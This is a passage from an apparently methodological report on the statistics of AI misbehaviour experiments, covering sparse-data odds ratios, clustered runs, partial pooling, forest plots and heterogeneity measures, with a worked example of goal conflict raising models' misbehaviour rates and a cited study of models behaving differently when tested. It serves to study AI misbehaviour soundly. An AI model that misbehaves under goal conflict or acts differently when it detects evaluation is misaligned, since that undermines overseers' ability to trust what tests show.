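where |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the coefficients. This determinant shrinks towards zero as predicted rates approach 0% or 100%, so the added term stops the estimates from running off to infinity. For a single two-by-two table, the result is exactly the same as adding one half to each count. But Firth's method also works in regressions with several factors. And it can be combined with a *profile-likelihood* interval, which contains every odds ratio that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods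 With Sparse Data Sets*, consider this kind of interval better for sparse data than one built from a standard error.

The *exact method* treats the total of 80 misbehaving runs as fixed and calculates the probability of each possible split between the two cells for any given odds ratio. Because one cell has no misbehaving runs, the best-fitting odds ratio is still infinite, so the method instead uses the odds ratio at which the observed split of 0 and 80 has a probability of one half. This gives an estimate of 189, with an interval that has no upper limit.

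A *weak prior* is a distribution that describes which odds ratios are plausible before anyone sees the data. The log F(2,2) prior in the table puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/39 and 39. The table gives the most probable odds ratio after combining this prior with the data, and a profile-likelihood interval like the one for Firth's method. A different weak prior can give a very different estimate. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates* describes a popular one by Gelman and colleagues, a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5. Using it for the log odds ratio would raise the most probable odds ratio for the empty-cell version of F from 132 to about 475.

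The methods give odds ratios between 26 and 33 when the control cell has four misbehaving runs, but from 132 to infinity when it has none, so the estimate then depends more on the method than on the data. The lower end of the interval varies much less between methods, and is at least 16 in every row that has an interval. It would be reasonable to report the counts and say that the odds ratio in such a scenario is probably above 16, without emphasising the point estimate.

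Gosho and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 5 to 20 expected events. The plain, Firth and exact estimates were all considerably biased. Log F priors reduced the bias when there was a real effect, while a different kind of prior did better when there was none. Since the experimenter doesn't know whether there is a real effect, it is worth trying more than one method.

Adding variables to the regression can make its estimates worse. Gosho and colleagues cite a study of newborn deaths in which the odds ratio for one complication of pregnancy was 21. It rose to 60 after the researchers adjusted for other variables, using a model with 14 covariates and only 17 deaths. An experiment that varies a dozen factors at once could have the same problem in a scenario with few misbehaving runs.

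### Runs that are not independent

The standard errors so far treat the 200 runs in each cell as independent observations, which is right if every run starts from the same text and differs only in the model's random choice of words. The runs can't be treated as independent if they use several versions of the text, the version affects misbehaviour, and the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about more than those versions.

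Experiments often contain such versions. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote eight goals for each environment, so runs of the same scenario can differ in the goal they give the model. In the transcript-review environment, a random seed chose which transcripts the model had to review. Järviniemi and colleagues believe this had a large effect on the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, but their regression did not include the seed. A more basic problem is that some runs may contain copied responses. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that custom research software may store a response and return it for an identical request, which would make one run look like several.

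Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play cooperation games. Rewording and moving one sentence raised cooperative choices from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40. If an experimenter used only one of those wordings for all of a scenario's runs, no number of runs would reveal that the result depended on the wording.

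When N runs fall into groups of m that share a version, they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between versions. In another part of the study, Nakajima gave the model 16 different personas and ran six games with each, for a total of 96 games per condition. With ρ between 0.86 and 0.96, the 96 games were worth only about 17 or 18 independent ones. Those values of ρ probably run high, because six games per persona are too few to measure it well. Nakajima's more cautious estimates, with medians from 0.47 to 0.71, would make the games worth between 21 and 29, which is still far below 96.

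Scenario F can illustrate this. Suppose its runs used eight goal texts, with 25 runs of each text in each cell. Under goal conflict, the model misbehaved in all 25 runs for three of the texts, in 5 runs for a fourth, and never for the other four. Without goal conflict, it misbehaved once for each of the first four texts. The totals are still 80 and 4, and the difference is still 38 points. But the differences for the eight texts are 96, 96, 96, 16, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, so three texts carry the effect in F, just as F carries the average effect across the six scenarios. Because the differences vary so much between texts, their average has a standard error of 17 points rather than 3.6, and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 78.

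Averaging by text, as in this example, is the simplest way to handle the problem. Another is to use *cluster-robust standard errors*, which let the analyst keep every run in the regression but add up the errors within each text before working out the uncertainty. A third is the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw eight goal texts at random from the original eight, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the runs of each drawn text, from both cells.
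3. Calculate the effect of goal conflict from those runs.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, the bootstrap gives an interval from 12 to 72 points, which is narrower than the interval calculated from the eight averages. It is probably too narrow, since eight texts can't represent the full range very well. Lin cautions that ordinary cluster-robust standard errors can also be too small with fewer than roughly 20 groups, and suggests corrected versions. With fewer than five groups, Lin would treat the results as essentially descriptive.

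None of this is necessary for a claim about these eight goal texts alone. For a broader claim, the experimenter should use many texts with a few runs each, rather than a few texts with many runs, and put every text in both cells. Pairing the cells by text removes differences in base rate between texts from the comparison, just as pairing by scenario does for scenarios.

### Separate and partially pooled estimates

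The table of six estimates treats every scenario as if the other five didn't exist. A *multilevel model* estimates them together. For scenario s, it has

log odds of misbehaviour = α_s + (β + b_s)x

where x is 1 with goal conflict and 0 without it. The intercept α_s allows each scenario its own base rate. β is the average effect, and b_s is how far the effect in scenario s departs from it. The model treats the b_s as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

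Some analyses leave out b_s, so they let scenarios differ in base rate but not in effect. The main analysis of Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, has a separate intercept for each combination of model and environment, but assumes that a factor has the same effect in every environment that varies it. Such an analysis can't show that one scenario carries the effect, because it has no term that lets the effect differ between scenarios. Lin recommends adding such terms, known as *random slopes*, when the experimental condition varies within an item, unless the software then fails to find a stable solution. Goal conflict varies within a scenario in this way.

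With random slopes, each scenario's estimate moves part of the way towards the average, which is why this is known as *partial pooling*. The result is approximately

β + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (separate estimate − β)

where SE is the standard error of the separate estimate. Noisy estimates move further than precise ones, and all of them move further when τ is small.

Pulling the scenario estimates towards their average is very useful in an experiment with many small scenarios. Imagine 24 scenarios with 50 runs per cell, a misbehaviour rate of about 20% and the same true effect in every scenario. By chance alone, the largest of the 24 odds ratios would typically be about 2.6 times the true value, and a reader might mistake that scenario for an outlier. If the model correctly estimated τ, the spread of true effects across scenarios, as close to zero, it would pull all 24 estimates close to their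 average.

It is less helpful when one scenario really is different. For the six scenarios, two common methods of estimating τ give 1.26 and 0.77. These are the odds ratios before and after partial pooling:

| Estimate | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 32.7 |
| Partially pooled, τ = 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 21.3 |
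| Partially pooled, τ = 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 12.7 |

F's estimate moves the most because it is the furthest from the average and the least precise, but it remains far above the others. D's estimate is the next least precise. It rises slightly even though D's own data show no difference, and most of that rise is due to F.

A cell with no misbehaving runs would make this worse. With τ at 1.26, F's own estimate gets 85% of the weight. If F's control cell had no misbehaving runs and the analyst added one half to each count, the larger standard error would cut that weight to 44%, even though the contrast between F's two cells would be sharper.

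The normal distribution is part of the problem, because it makes a scenario as extreme as F look very unlikely. A distribution with heavier tails would pull F less toward the average. But six scenarios are too few to estimate τ well, let alone the shape of the distribution. When the question is whether one scenario carries the average, the separate estimates should come first, with the partially pooled ones beside them to show which apparent differences could be noise.

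## Drawing and reading the forest plot

A *forest plot* puts the separate estimates on one chart, with a row for each scenario and the pooled effect at the bottom. The format comes from medicine, where each row is usually a trial. *Charting the landscape of graphical displays for meta-analysis and systematic reviews* dates the first one to 1982 at the latest. This is a plain-text version for the six scenarios:

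```
Scenario  Without  With     
A         40/200   44/200          ---+o---
B         20/200   24/200          ---+o-----
C         100/200  104/200          --+o--
D         10/200   10/200       ------o------
E         60/200   56/200         ---o+--
F         4/200    80/200             |                 -------o--------
                                      |
Inverse variance                      <o=>
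Mantel-Haenszel                       | <o=>
Random effects                       <====o====>

Odds ratio (log axis)       0.25 0.5  1    2    4    8    16   32   64   128
```

Each "o" shows an odds ratio, and the line through it covers the 95% confidence interval. The vertical line is at 1, which means no effect. The bottom three rows show pooled odds ratios from three methods, and angle brackets mark the ends of their intervals.

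### Building the plot

1. Give every scenario a row, even if it has no usable odds ratio. A scenario with no misbehaviour in either cell gets its counts and a note, but no marker.
2. Use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same width. This is the usual choice for ratios, according to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and it makes the intervals look symmetrical. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 92, the intervals for A to E would all be squeezed into about 2% of the width.
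3. Mark each estimate and its interval. Graphics programs usually draw the estimate as a square whose area shows the scenario's weight in the pooled effect.
4. Print the raw counts beside each row. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta analysis* uses this layout, with another column for the weights. The counts let a reader see that F's odds ratio of 32.7 depends on only four misbehaving runs in one cell.
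5. Put scenarios from the same family under one heading, with a combined estimate for the family. Without the heading, several variants of F would look like separate confirmations.
6. Draw the pooled effect below the rows, usually as a diamond, and name the method that produced it.

A second panel can show the same effects in percentage points. Some plots also have a vertical line at the pooled effect, which *A critical review of graphics for subgroup analyses in clinical trials* recommends for spotting rows that differ from it. With only six rows, this comparison is a bit circular because the pooled effect includes F, which shifts the line towards F's own effect.

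Readers new to forest plots often look at the wrong rows. *Meta-analytic rain cloud plots* (Fitzgerald, Khella and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey of decision-makers in education, in which fewer than 60% could tell from a forest plot which study had the most weight. The most common wrong answer was the study with the widest interval. In the plot above, F has the widest interval and the least inverse-variance weight of the six.

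Their alternative leaves out the intervals for individual studies and places the more heavily weighted studies higher up. In their experiment, readers scored 0.34 standard deviations higher with it than with a forest plot. It suits readers who mainly want the average. But with inverse-variance weights it would show F as a small dot near the bottom, so it is a poor way to check whether one scenario carries the effect.

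### How the weights change the pooled effect

The same 2,400 runs give quite different pooled effects:

| Method | F's weight | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | 4.5% | odds ratio 1.23 | 0.99 to 1.53 |
| Mantel-Haenszel | 1.6% | odds ratio 1.55 | 1.27 to 1.90 |
| Random effects | 13.5% | odds ratio 1.69 | 0.86 to 3.30 |
| Plain mean of the differences | 16.7% | 7 points | 3.9 to 10.1 |

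The *inverse-variance* method averages the scenarios' log odds ratios, weighting each by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of that log odds ratio. In medicine, these weights mostly reflect the size of each trial. Here every scenario has 400 runs, so the weights depend on how often the model misbehaves. C gets 31% of the weight because its misbehaviour rate is near 50%, and D gets 6% because its rate is 5%, although nobody designing the experiment chose to count C five times as much as D.

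F's weight is low partly because its effect is large. A and F each have 84 misbehaving runs. A's are split 40 and 44 between the two conditions, which gives it 21% of the weight. F's are split 4 and 80, and the small count of 4 makes its standard error much larger. Deeks and colleagues warn that these standard errors can be poorly estimated when events are scarce. Among pooling methods that don't allow for variation in the true effects, they generally prefer Mantel-Haenszel.

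The *Mantel-Haenszel* odds ratio is

Σ(m₁g₀/N) / Σ(m₀g₁/N)

where m₁ and m₀ are the misbehaving runs with and without goal conflict, g₁ and g₀ are the other runs, and N is the scenario's total number of runs. The formula amounts to a weighted average of the odds ratios themselves, not their logarithms. F's weight is only 1.6%, but 1.6% of 32.7 is 0.52, a third of the pooled value. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each scenario and one shared effect, the form that Järviniemi and colleagues use, gives a similar odds ratio of 1.57 when fitted by maximum likelihood.

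A *random-effects* model assumes that the true effects vary between scenarios with standard deviation τ, and weights each scenario by

1 / (SE² + τ²)

Scenario C has an SE² of 0.04 and scenario F has 0.28, so inverse-variance weighting gives C about seven times F's weight. The random-effects row in the table uses a τ of 0.77. Adding τ² (0.59) to both variances reduces that ratio to 1.4. If true effects vary, even a perfectly measured scenario is only one example of them, so extra precision in C matters less.

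This gives an outlier more influence in two ways. F makes τ large, because the estimates for A to E are so close together that τ would be zero without F. The large τ then raises F's weight from 4.5% to 13.5%. With the other estimate of τ, 1.26, F's weight is 15.3% and the pooled odds ratio is 1.79. As τ grows, F's weight approaches one sixth.

The random-effects interval is wider because it allows for this variation, but it is probably still too narrow because its calculation treats τ as known. Deeks and colleagues criticise this approach when there are few studies. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which they describe as a better choice in most such cases, gives a wider interval, from 0.44 to 6.5.

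The plain mean difference is the easiest to defend for a claim about the average over these six scenarios, because it gives every scenario the same weight. Inverse-variance weights would be a strange choice on the difference scale. Scenario D would get 39% of the weight, because rare misbehaviour makes the estimated difference more precise, and the pooled effect would be 6.0 points. The experimenter should choose the method before seeing the results. Deeks and colleagues say that nobody should use a heterogeneity test to choose between fixed and random effects.

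It is sometimes best to leave the diamond out. Deeks and colleagues consider this an option when results vary a lot, particularly in direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether language models behave differently when tested in Indian languages, had this problem with models rather than scenarios. Its pooled odds ratios for language averaged opposite effects in different models, so the researchers also reported the effects for each model separately.

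### Adding the spread that chance would produce

The rows of a forest plot would scatter somewhat even if goal conflict had the same effect in every scenario. *Stimulus plots*, which Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis introduced in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, show how much scatter to expect. One panel shows each stimulus's average result in both conditions. The other sorts the differences between conditions from smallest to largest and plots them against the range expected if every stimulus had the same true effect.

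The expected line slopes upwards, which can be confusing at first. Simonsohn explains the slope with an example of five people who each flip 20 coins. Each can expect 10 heads, but the person with the fewest will typically get about 7 and the person with the most about 13.

A simulation can produce the same line for the six scenarios:

1. Assume that goal conflict adds 7 points in every scenario, and keep each scenario's average misbehaviour rate as observed.
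2. Simulate 200 runs per cell and calculate the six differences.
3. Sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then average all the smallest differences, all the second smallest, and so on.

The expected values below come from a normal approximation to this procedure:

| Difference in points | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
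| Expected with one shared effect | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Observed | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |

Five of the observed differences are below the expected line and one is far above it, as happens when a single scenario produces most of the average effect. If the scenarios shared one effect, the largest difference would exceed 17 points in only about 5% of experiments. The graded pattern from the start of the report (1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 17 when sorted) would look like a somewhat steeper version of the expected line.

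*Package ‘statuser’* (Simonsohn, 2026) provides an R function that draws both panels. By default, it estimates the expected range from 1,000 resamples of the data. The user has to specify which answers came from the same participant, because treating them as independent would make the expected range wrong. The same problem arises in an AI experiment when runs share a goal text.

Simonsohn's reanalyses of two psychology experiments show how these plots can be used. In the experiment on revealing secrets, the stories at both ends of the plot stood out. The story about self-harm was at the top. The effect was reversed in the story at the bottom, in which a woman surprises her husband with opera tickets, either because she kept them secret for months or because she forgot to put the date on their calendar. Simonsohn suspected that readers saw nothing immoral in this, so doing it on purpose only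 made it nicer. He calls both this explanation and the one for the self-harm story speculation. Such guesses are useful for designing the next experiment, which could drop or rewrite the suspect stories.

In the posing experiment, 105 students each chose partners from 20 sets of four photographs. Black candidates were chosen at nearly the same average rate in each pose, so the original paper concluded that pose did not influence choices of Black partners. Simonsohn found that pose changed the rate for individual Black candidates by 12.7 points on average, ignoring direction, compared with 11.0 points for White candidates. Some of that is noise, because an average that ignores direction is above zero even when pose has no effect. If about half the students saw each candidate in each pose, chance alone would produce roughly 6 points. The effects in both directions still look real, given how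 many candidates showed a significant difference, but the gap between 12.7 and 11.0 means little. Simonsohn could not investigate why the effects differed because the original researchers did not share the photographs. AI researchers who publish a plot like this should also publish the scenario texts.

### Common misreadings

The easiest mistake is to compare which rows are significant. In the graded pattern, goal conflict raises the number of misbehaving runs from 100 to 134 in C and from 4 to 8 in F. The odds ratios are almost identical, at 2.03 and 2.04. But C's interval runs from 1.35 to 3.04 and F's from 0.60 to 6.9, so a reader who checks only whether each interval includes 1 will conclude that goal conflict matters in C and not in F.

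A wide gap between two p-values can be noise. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would find convincing. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the estimated effects differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Effects can also differ when their p-values are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of one trial with an effect of 3 and a standard error of 1, and another with an effect of 12 and a standard error of 4. Both have p = 0.003, but the difference between their effects has p = 0.03.

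The right comparison is between the effects themselves. In the original data, subtracting A's log odds ratio from F's shows that F's odds ratio is 29 times A's, with a 95% interval from 9 to 90.

Judging a difference by whether intervals overlap is a related mistake, which *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes as common in those fields. If another scenario went from 40 misbehaving runs to 72, its odds ratio would be 2.25, with an interval from 1.43 to 3.53. That interval would overlap with A's, which runs from 0.70 to 1.83, but the difference between the two odds ratios would be significant (p = 0.04). However, if two independent 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and F's interval doesn't overlap with any of the others.

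Both checks are valid only if the reader chose that pair of scenarios before seeing the plot. Six rows give 15 possible pairs. If all six true effects were equal and the estimates equally precise, the highest and lowest rows would still differ "significantly" in about 37% of experiments. A reader who picks the extremes after seeing the plot needs a test that covers all the rows at once.

Counting the rows on each side of 1 ignores the size of the effects. In the example, four rows are above 1, one is below and D is exactly on it, so A's four extra misbehaving runs count as much as F's 76. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, accept counts of direction when little else is available, along with a *sign test*, which checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would be likely to produce. For four rows against one, p is 0.38.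 The test can't distinguish the similar-effect pattern from the graded one, because both have all six rows above 1 and so give p = 0.03.

McKenzie and Brennan reject any count of *significant* rows. Suppose goal conflict has a true odds ratio of 1.5 in every scenario, with 200 runs per cell and a 20% baseline rate. Each scenario then has about a 40% chance of reaching significance. The chance that most scenarios reach significance is 18% with six scenarios and about 2% with 100. As scenarios are added, a reader who counts significant rows would become more confident that goal conflict has no effect in most scenarios, even though it has the same effect in all of them.

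Sorting the rows by estimated effect can also mislead, because the sorted estimates form a trend even when every scenario has the same true effect. Under the shared 7-point effect in the simulation, the top scenario would typically show 12 points and the bottom one 2. A researcher who looked for what the top few scenarios had in common would be explaining noise. The expected line helps to prevent this, as does ordering the rows by something fixed in advance, such as the type of misbehaviour. Ordering them by the misbehaviour rate without goal conflict is less safe, because the estimated effect is calculated partly from that rate. A count that is low by chance moves the scenario towards the start of the list and also raises its estimated effect.

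The last mistake is to plot only the partially pooled estimates. *Charting the landscape of graphical displays for meta-analysis and systematic reviews* describes *shrinkage plots*, a regular variant of the forest plot that shows the estimates from a Bayesian model. Partial pooling pulls F towards the others, so plotting only these estimates would make the scenarios look more alike than the data suggest. Plotting fitted values from a model with one shared effect would be even worse. Because A and F both have 84 misbehaving runs, that model gives both scenarios about 35 misbehaving runs without goal conflict and 49 with it, although the observed counts in F are 4 and 80. Drawing the separate estimates as solid markers and the partially pooled ones as hollow markers in the same row shows how far partial pooling has moved each scenario's estimate.

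## Testing and measuring how much the effect varies

Comparing only the highest and lowest rows of the forest plot, F and E, would overstate the evidence that the effect varies, because the reader would have picked those two after seeing the results. An *interaction test* uses all six rows. It gives the probability that the estimated effects would differ at least this much if goal conflict had the same true effect in every scenario.

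### Comparing two regressions

The test fits two logistic regressions to the same runs. The first gives each scenario s its own base rate but only one shared effect:

log odds of misbehaviour = α_s + βx

The second gives each scenario its own effect as well:

log odds of misbehaviour = α_s + β_s x

As before, x is 1 with goal conflict and 0 without it. The second regression has 12 coefficients and the first has 7, so the second will fit better even if the extra five only capture noise. The *likelihood-ratio statistic* measures how much better:

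LR = 2(ln L₂ − ln L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the highest likelihoods the two regressions can reach. If the effect is the same everywhere, LR roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios. It then averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 in only 5% of experiments. For the six scenarios it is 84.8, and F alone contributes 71.7 of that.

This version of the test is convenient when an experiment varies several factors, because the analyst can include the other factors in both regressions. It assumes that runs are independent, so LR will be too large if runs share goal texts and the texts affect the outcome.

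### Cochran's Q and the Breslow-Day test

*Cochran's Q* tests the same hypothesis using only the log odds ratios and their standard errors:

Q = Σ w_s(y_s − ȳ)²

Here y_s is the log odds ratio in scenario s, w_s is 1/SE², and ȳ is the inverse-variance weighted average of the y_s, which is 0.21 in the example.

| Scenario | Log odds ratio | Weight | Distance from average | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
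| A | 0.12 | 16.6 | −0.09 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.20 | 9.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.08 | 25.0 | −0.13 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.00 | 4.8 | −0.21 | 0.2 |
| E | −0.10 | 20.6 | −0.30 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.49 | 3.6 | 3.28 | 39.0 |

The total is 41.6. Compared with the same chi-square distribution, this gives a p-value of about 7 in 100 million.

The *Breslow-Day test* compares the number of misbehaving runs with goal conflict in each scenario to the number expected if every scenario had the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 1.55. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance. For the six scenarios, it is 70.8.

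All three tests reject a shared effect, but Q is much the smallest. The reason is F's control cell. Q divides by the variance of F's own estimate, which is large because the cell contains only four misbehaving runs. The other two tests calculate the variation they expect from the shared-effect model, under which that cell would contain about 35. Emptying the cell makes the problem obvious:

| Misbehaving runs in F | Q | Breslow-Day | Likelihood ratio |
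|---|---|---|---|
| 4 without goal conflict, 80 with | 41.6 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| 0 without goal conflict, 80 with | 15.8 | 82.4 | 111 |

In the second row, Q is calculated with one half added to F's counts. F now differs even more from the other scenarios, and two of the statistics rise, but Q falls by more than half. Jackson and White (2018) describe the cause in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* An unusually low count raises both the log odds ratio and its estimated variance, although the standard method treats the variance as known.

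Breslow-Day also performed better than the usual Q test in simulations. Kulinskaya and Dollinger (2015), in *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran’s Q-statistic*, simulated sets of 5 to 40 studies. With 45 people per arm, an event rate of 10% and no treatment effect, the usual Q test rejected a true null hypothesis less than 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Breslow-Day's rejection rate almost always stayed between 4% and 6%. They recommend Breslow-Day for routine use, except with very sparse data, where it performs badly or may be undefined and they offer a corrected version of Q instead. In a review of 17 trials of doctors' advice to stop smoking, the usual Q test gave p = 0.069, Breslow-Day gave 0.051 and the corrected Q gave 0.037. The correct value, estimated from a million simulated data sets, was 0.033.

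### Permutation and simulation

When cells are small, an analyst may prefer to use a *permutation test* instead of relying on the chi-square distribution. The analyst shuffles the labels "with goal conflict" and "without goal conflict" among the runs within each scenario, recalculates the statistic after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one.

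But shuffling creates data in which goal conflict has no effect in any scenario, while the hypothesis being tested is that it has the same effect in every scenario. No effect and a shared effect give similar distributions of Q when the cells have ample counts, but the distributions can differ when misbehaviour is rare or the shared effect is strong. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) discusses the underlying difficulty, which is that a permutation test of equal effects would be exact if the analyst knew the shared effect, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same data.

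A *parametric bootstrap* builds the estimated shared effect into the simulated data:

1. Fit the regression with one shared effect, and note the misbehaviour rate it predicts for each cell.
2. Simulate 200 runs per cell at those rates.
3. Fit both regressions to the simulated runs and calculate LR.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one.

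The cancer study *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history* used this method to test 72 possible interactions between genetic variants and other risk factors. With 10,000 simulated data sets, the adjusted p-values matched those from a standard permutation test to two decimal places. The choice between the two methods therefore probably matters little in large samples, but the bootstrap is safer for a scenario with four misbehaving runs in one cell.

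### Measuring the variation

A small p-value shows that the effects differ but not by how much. Higgins and colleagues argue for estimating how much effects vary instead of testing whether they are equal, because they find it hard to believe that effects in different studies could ever be exactly equal unless they were all zero. Exact equality is just as hard to believe for scenarios with different stories and tasks.

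The most popular measure is *I²*, the estimated share of the variation between estimates that does not come from sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where k is the number of scenarios. If Q is below k − 1, I² is set to zero. In the example it is (41.6 − 5)/41.6, or 88%.

The other measure is *τ*, the standard deviation of the true effects. The most common estimate of it, by DerSimonian and Laird, is

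τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

which also becomes zero if Q is below k − 1. In the example it is 36.6/62.1, or 0.59, so τ is 0.77.

A standard deviation (τ) of 0.77 on the log scale is hard for most readers to interpret. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend converting it to exp(τ), which is 2.2 here. If the true log odds ratios followed a normal distribution, about two thirds of the true odds ratios would lie within a factor of 2.2 of the random-effects average of 1.69, or between about 0.8 and 3.6.

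### Why I² is not a size

I² depends on how precisely the experimenter measured each scenario. The next table keeps the six odds ratios fixed and changes only the precision.

| Precision | Q | I² | τ² | 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.46 to 3.3 |
| As observed, 200 runs per cell | 41.6 | 88% | 0.59 | 0.16 to 17 |
| Ten times, 2,000 runs per cell | 416 | 99% | 0.66 | 0.16 to 21 |

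With ten times the runs, Q rises tenfold and I² approaches 100%, although F is no further from the other scenarios than before. τ² barely changes. At a tenth of the precision, sampling error could explain all of the observed variation, so I² and τ² are both zero. The last column gives the range in which the true effect in a new scenario should fall, which a later part of this section explains. This range is narrowest with the least data because the calculation assumes there is no variation between scenarios when the data are too imprecise to detect any.

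Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, object to this kind of table because estimates from a larger experiment would move towards their true values, not stay the same. So they drew new estimates at each level of precision, using 70 trials of a heart attack treatment as a model. I² was 19% at the original size, 29% with four times the precision, 85% with 16 times and 96% with 64 times, while τ² varied randomly between 0.008 and 0.028. I² therefore still rises with precision when the simulation is realistic.

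This is a bigger problem for AI experiments than for medicine, because adding runs is easier than adding scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute study of goal conflict averaged about 57,000 runs per environment. Suppose the true odds ratios in a set of scenarios typically differ by only 5% (τ = 0.05) and the model misbehaves in about 20% of runs. With 200 runs per cell, these differences would make up about 4% of the total variation in the estimated odds ratios. With 20,000 runs per cell, they would make up 80%, and six scenarios would give a Q of about 25. That is highly significant, even though hardly anyone would care about the difference between odds ratios of 1.50 and 1.58.

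Rücker and colleagues report that the Cochrane handbook gives an I² of 75% to 100% as a rough guide to "considerable heterogeneity". *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for fixed cut-offs such as 50%. Rücker and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much variation would matter on the scale of the effect itself. For example, a researcher who thinks odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to combine could set a limit of about 0.22 for τ. An AI lab could pre-register such a limit.

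### Estimates from a handful of scenarios

With six scenarios, all of these measures are uncertain. Even if all six true effects were equal, I² would exceed 30% in about a fifth of experiments and 50% in about 8%. In *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, von Hippel (2015) calculated that, with seven studies, I² averaged 12% when the true share was zero, because sampling error can push I² up but it can't fall below zero. When the true share was 80%, I² averaged only 52%. von Hippel recommends reporting a confidence interval alongside I² or in place of it.

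The tests also miss a lot of real variation. Bagheri, Ayatollahi and Jafari (2011), in *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials*, simulated trials with four, six or eight hospitals. With six hospitals and the lowest variance they tried (0.2 on the log odds scale), Breslow-Day detected the variation 32% of the time with 20 patients per arm and 84% of the time with 100. A test based on Q did slightly worse, and a likelihood-ratio test of whether τ is zero in a multilevel model did worst.

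*Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) describes the DerSimonian-Laird method of estimating τ as the most popular but rather biased, and prefers *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). REML assumes that the true effects are normally distributed and picks the τ that makes the observed spread most likely, after allowing for the average being estimated from the same data. For the six scenarios, REML gives a τ of 1.26, while DerSimonian-Laird gives 0.77. The difference is large because DerSimonian-Laird uses inverse-variance weights, which give very little influence to F, the scenario responsible for the spread.

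With only six scenarios, the interval for τ is wide. The *Q-profile* method recalculates Q for different values of τ, using weights of 1/(SE² + τ²), and keeps every τ that gives an unsurprising Q, which for 5 degrees of freedom means a Q between 0.83 and 12.8. Here the interval runs from about 0.72 to 3.4, and the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of 0.77 is close to the bottom of it. On Chatfield and colleagues' interpretation of τ, true odds ratios could typically differ from the average by anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30.

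Uncertainty about τ also affects the interval for the average effect. The *Hartung-Knapp* method rescales the usual squared standard error by

Σ w*_s(y_s − ȳ*)² / (k − 1)

where w* are the random-effects weights and ȳ* is the random-effects average. It then uses a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom in place of a normal one. With REML, this gives an average odds ratio of 1.79 and an interval from 0.43 to 7.4. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, note that such methods improve on the conventional approach in some situations. Jackson and White point out a drawback, which is that the result is sometimes less cautious than an analysis that assumes no variation at all. This can happen when the estimates are close together by luck, because the scaling factor then falls below 1.

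### The prediction interval

A confidence interval for the average does not indicate what a new scenario would show. Higgins and colleagues proposed a *prediction interval* for that purpose:

ȳ* ± t × √(τ² + SE(ȳ*)²)

where t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The interval combines the spread of the true effects with the uncertainty of their average. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, the calculation for the six scenarios is

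0.52 ± 2.78 × √(0.59 + 0.12) = 0.52 ± 2.33

The interval runs from 0.16 to 17 on the odds-ratio scale, so in a new scenario goal conflict might divide the odds of misbehaviour by about six or multiply them by 17.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the method. REML widens it to between 0.04 and 80. Using a normal distribution instead of the t distribution, as the metafor package does by default, narrows the DerSimonian-Laird interval to between 0.33 and 8.8. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues see no convincing theoretical basis for using the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom (*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, 2026).

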